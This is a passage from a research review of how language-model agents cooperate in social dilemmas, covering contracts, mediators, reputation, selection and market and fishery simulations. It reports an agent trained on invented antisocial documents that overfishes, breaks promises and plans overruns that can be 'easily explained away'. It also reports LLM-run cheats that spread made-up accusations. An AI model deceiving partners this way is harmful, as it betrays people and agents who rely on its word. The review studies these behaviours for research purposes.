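| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate the effect of selection. They started with a population split equally among the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more. They couldn't do this for reputation because partners kept changing, so no fixed pairing had its own payoff.

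Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o still cooperated often, and selection eliminated it. The newer models nearly always defected, even those that didn't reason first, which counts against the idea that reasoning alone makes models free-ride. The instruction to maximise points probably contributed to the defection, since the agents in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had no such goal.

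With a mechanism in place, selection favoured cooperation, which is encouraging. But only the mix of models changed during selection. Each model's behaviour stayed the same, and no new type of defector could enter. Exploiting the others gave no advantage among these six models, but a cleverer exploiter might still succeed.

On the same scale, repetition worked much better in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where it scored 0.77, than in the three-player public goods game, where it scored 0.33. In the public goods game, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributor. Contracts can charge the free rider alone, and they scored 0.88 in that game.

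### How a contract changes the game

In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Both players could sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player.

| Player's move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
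|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

Under the contract, each player earns one point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. The contract is a contingent reward, but the two payments cancel if both players cooperate, so it avoids the running cost that ordinary rewards have when everybody cooperates. The experimenter enforces the payments, so neither player has to wonder whether the other will carry out a threat.

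Agents wrote such contracts well for some games. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. But a contract can also transfer points unfairly. With contracts in that game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that players earn when everyone free rides, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 they earn when everyone cooperates. These averages varied a lot between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice when other models occasionally defected.

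### The threat behind all four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, such as everyone defecting, then any of the mechanisms lets players reach that outcome in an equilibrium whose threats are credible. Repetition and reputation require a high enough continuation probability, and reputation also requires the fuller record.

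Every part of the proof relies on a threat like grim trigger. In repeated games, players use grim trigger itself. With reputation, they defect against anyone who has cheated a player in good standing. A mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it. If anyone refuses, it defects on behalf of those who delegated. With contracts, players defect if the group doesn't adopt the contract, and anyone who defects has to pay if the group adopts it.

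A group's peaceful cooperation under any of these mechanisms can still depend on what would happen to a defector. As with the folk theorem, players may not find the cooperative outcome. The measured scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80.

Reputation may have done worst because the agents threatened to punish defection without promising to spare partners who cooperated, and Schelling thought a threat may need such a promise. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Some of this gap may reflect timing, because only first-round partners lacked a record and agents may have become more suspicious later.

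Cooperation was slightly lower with the fuller record, even though players need that record to tell a justified refusal from ordinary cheating. The agents may have had trouble using the extra information.

#### How the models justified their choices

The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the agents' written reasoning, except for the Gemini version without reasoning, which gave none. Agents most commonly justified their choices by their own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. Under repetition and reputation, they also often mentioned trust or influencing others' later behaviour, but they rarely did so under mediation and contracts. Such reasons fit repetition and reputation because a move can affect later rounds only under those two.

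Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the models understand that cooperation can be the best choice for a selfish player. The pattern is decent evidence that the models recognised which kind of game they were in, but it doesn't show that their stated reasons produced their moves. In the public goods game, where repetition did poorly, agents mentioned their own payoff about 90% of the time and mentioned influence over others less often than in the other games.

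### The chance of another round

An agent that calculates deterrence should cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner. Tewolde and colleagues tested continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing the probability had no clear effect with repetition, but with reputation, agents cooperated more at lower probabilities, the opposite of what we would expect if they were calculating deterrence.

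These results count less against the view that the models calculate deterrence than they first appear to. A defector in this game gains 1 point once, then loses 1 point in every later round under grim trigger, so the threat works at any continuation probability of at least 0.5. All three values are above that, so an agent that did this calculation would cooperate at all of them, as would one that had merely learned to cooperate in repeated games. Still, a careful agent facing unreliable partners should have become somewhat more cautious at 0.7, where the expected punishment exceeds the gain by a smaller margin.

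The odd result for reputation may come partly from the scoring. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended. A lower continuation probability shifts weight to the opening rounds, when agents knew little about one another and cooperated more readily. The score could therefore rise even if the agents' behavior did not change.

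A probability of 0.3 would make a better test. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped cooperating at 0.25, so at least one model reacts when the future becomes too short for a threat to work.

### Selection in larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in words and then turn them into code, which made very large groups practical to simulate. Half of the strategies came from prompts that asked for selfish behaviour and half from prompts that asked for concern for the group. In a simulated population of 512 users, lower earners tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners.

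The table shows how close the population came to the best possible total payoff after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups, where free riding gained more points and the other players' response did less to deter it. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, and could respond only by stopping their own cooperation. In the public goods game, when one player in a group of 64 did that, each other player lost 0.03 points, too little to deter a free rider who gained 0.97. In a group of four, each other player lost 0.5 points, and free riding also gained only 0.5.

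Small groups can also preserve cooperation because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough to attract imitators. This can work even when free riders outearn cooperators within every mixed group.

In the public goods game, payoffs with Claude's and GPT's strategies also collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies fell to around 40%, apparently because many of those strategies cooperate only if enough others do. GPT-4o showed a similar tendency when grouped with o1. Without a sanction aimed at defectors, conditional cooperators protect themselves by withdrawing cooperation from the whole group.

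### When defectors join

#### A marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market in which 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each made one kind of good and had to trade for two others. A trader could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own. The researchers added four scripted cheats after 50 rounds, four more after 100 and eight more after 150, by which time cheats made up nearly half the market. The table shows how much the average honest agent gained under five of the eight sets of rules.

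| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Total, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Costly sanctions, which let an agent give up one unit of its own utility to take three from another, did worst. Ng and Shen say this was because agents left the sanctioning to others. But if nobody had sanctioned, the results should have resembled those with messages only. Instead, agents earned 40% less even before the first cheat arrived.

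Too much punishment would explain this better. Each unit spent on punishment destroys four in total, so spending only about 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the whole gap in the first 50 rounds. Agents might also have traded less to avoid sanctions. The paper doesn't report how many sanctions the agents imposed, so we can't tell whether punishment caused the gap.

The mediator prevented cheating because, if both traders used it, neither could keep the goods without delivering. It also charged no fee. Contracts did much worse than in *CoopEval*. Agents had to propose, sign and carry out each contract, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. A mechanism that works well in a two-move game may be too cumbersome for everyday trade.

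Ng and Shen also attacked the mediated market with cheats run by a language model. In the most harmful of six versions, the cheats sent traders messages citing real trades but made up bad motives for them, and honest agents' gains fell by 13.3%. The first version raised those gains by 14%, which the researchers think happened because it gave honest agents more chances to trade. But they ran each version only once, so chance alone may explain differences of this size. Chance may also explain the ranking of the rules.

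#### A fishery

A single defector can end cooperation if the others can only complain. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described people as using AI mainly to exploit others. They put it in a fishing simulation with four agents that hadn't had this training. The lake started with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to 100 tons. Five agents could therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely.

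Groups made up entirely of ordinary agents lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. None of the 15 groups with one antisocial agent did, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. When the added agent was instead trained on documents about people who use AI to help others, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. So adding an agent with different training doesn't by itself explain the disruption.

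The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. When the others objected, it often promised to do better, but 82% of the time its next catch exceeded the amount it had promised. In one run, it planned to exceed the limit by an amount that could be "easily explained away" afterwards. Anagnou and Salge warn that, in tests of sanctions on language models, an agent may apologise without changing what it does.

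The other four agents had no good way to respond to the offender. After a first month in which the offender caught 23.3 tons and the others caught 10 tons each, the fish stock would recover to about 73 tons. To bring it back to 100, all five agents together could catch only 23 tons in the next month. If the offender took that much again, the others would have to catch nothing. Fishing more in retaliation would have emptied the lake sooner. The four needed a way to fine or expel the offender, which the simulation did not provide.

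### Taking the sanctions away

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, switched off punishment partway through a simulation of a shared resource. Cooperation then declined rapidly and the resource ran out sooner. But the ten agents in this test followed fixed mathematical rules and sometimes copied those who earned more. Once overharvesting went unpunished, copying high earners would spread it. The result shows the effect of selection without punishment, but it is little evidence of how a language model would respond.

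In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with language models, agents that could neither see how their peers were doing nor vote on a shared rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Agents that voted but couldn't learn from more successful peers lasted 27.1 rounds, and those that started with selfish beliefs lasted 38.2. Copying whoever is currently doing well can evidently make cooperation less stable, as the comparison between free riders and contributors would suggest.

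If language models did keep cooperating after punishment ended, we would still need to know why. Anagnou and Salge distinguish between a norm that group members internalised after the group had enforced it and a habit that models inherited from human text. People may have enforced the norm behind such a habit, but the models never did. The GPT-4o-mini agents that kept contributing in a group without sanctions may have had this kind of habit. It could be quite durable when sanctions disappear and still not protect the group from a free rider who joins.

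### How fragile rewards make cooperation

Rewards make cooperation fragile when everybody receives them, because free riders benefit too. Rewards that depend on behavior can work. Claude's donors became more generous over ten generations, although gifts they could withhold were almost the only incentive. But those gifts doubled in value, whereas the reward tokens in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gained no value when transferred. Even a group that denied those tokens to free riders would therefore earn less than the free riders.

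Someone also has to respond to defection in a way that affects the defector. The response needn't be punishment, as the mediator shows, but a complaint the defector can ignore or a protest that mostly hurts other contributors isn't enough.

Selection works against agents that lower their own payoff by responding to defection. Mediators and the regulator took this burden off the traders, and a well-designed contract lowers no one's payoff while everyone complies. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proposes another low-burden response, in which agents spread critical gossip about defectors as a "cost-free verbal punishment". This depends on listeners being willing to shun the defector, though, and false gossip is just as easy to spread. The most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's marketplace relied largely on misleading messages.

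None of these studies tests enforcement by reward alone as defectors join. Vallinder and Hughes come closest, but in their game a gift was both the cooperative act and the reward for it, and no outsider joined. Researchers could test this by letting a group of language-model agents reward but not punish one another, adding a scripted free rider halfway through, and then replacing low earners with copies of high earners. If contributors reward only one another, free riding should still spread when a reward token adds only one token to its recipient's earnings, but contributors should persist when it adds three.
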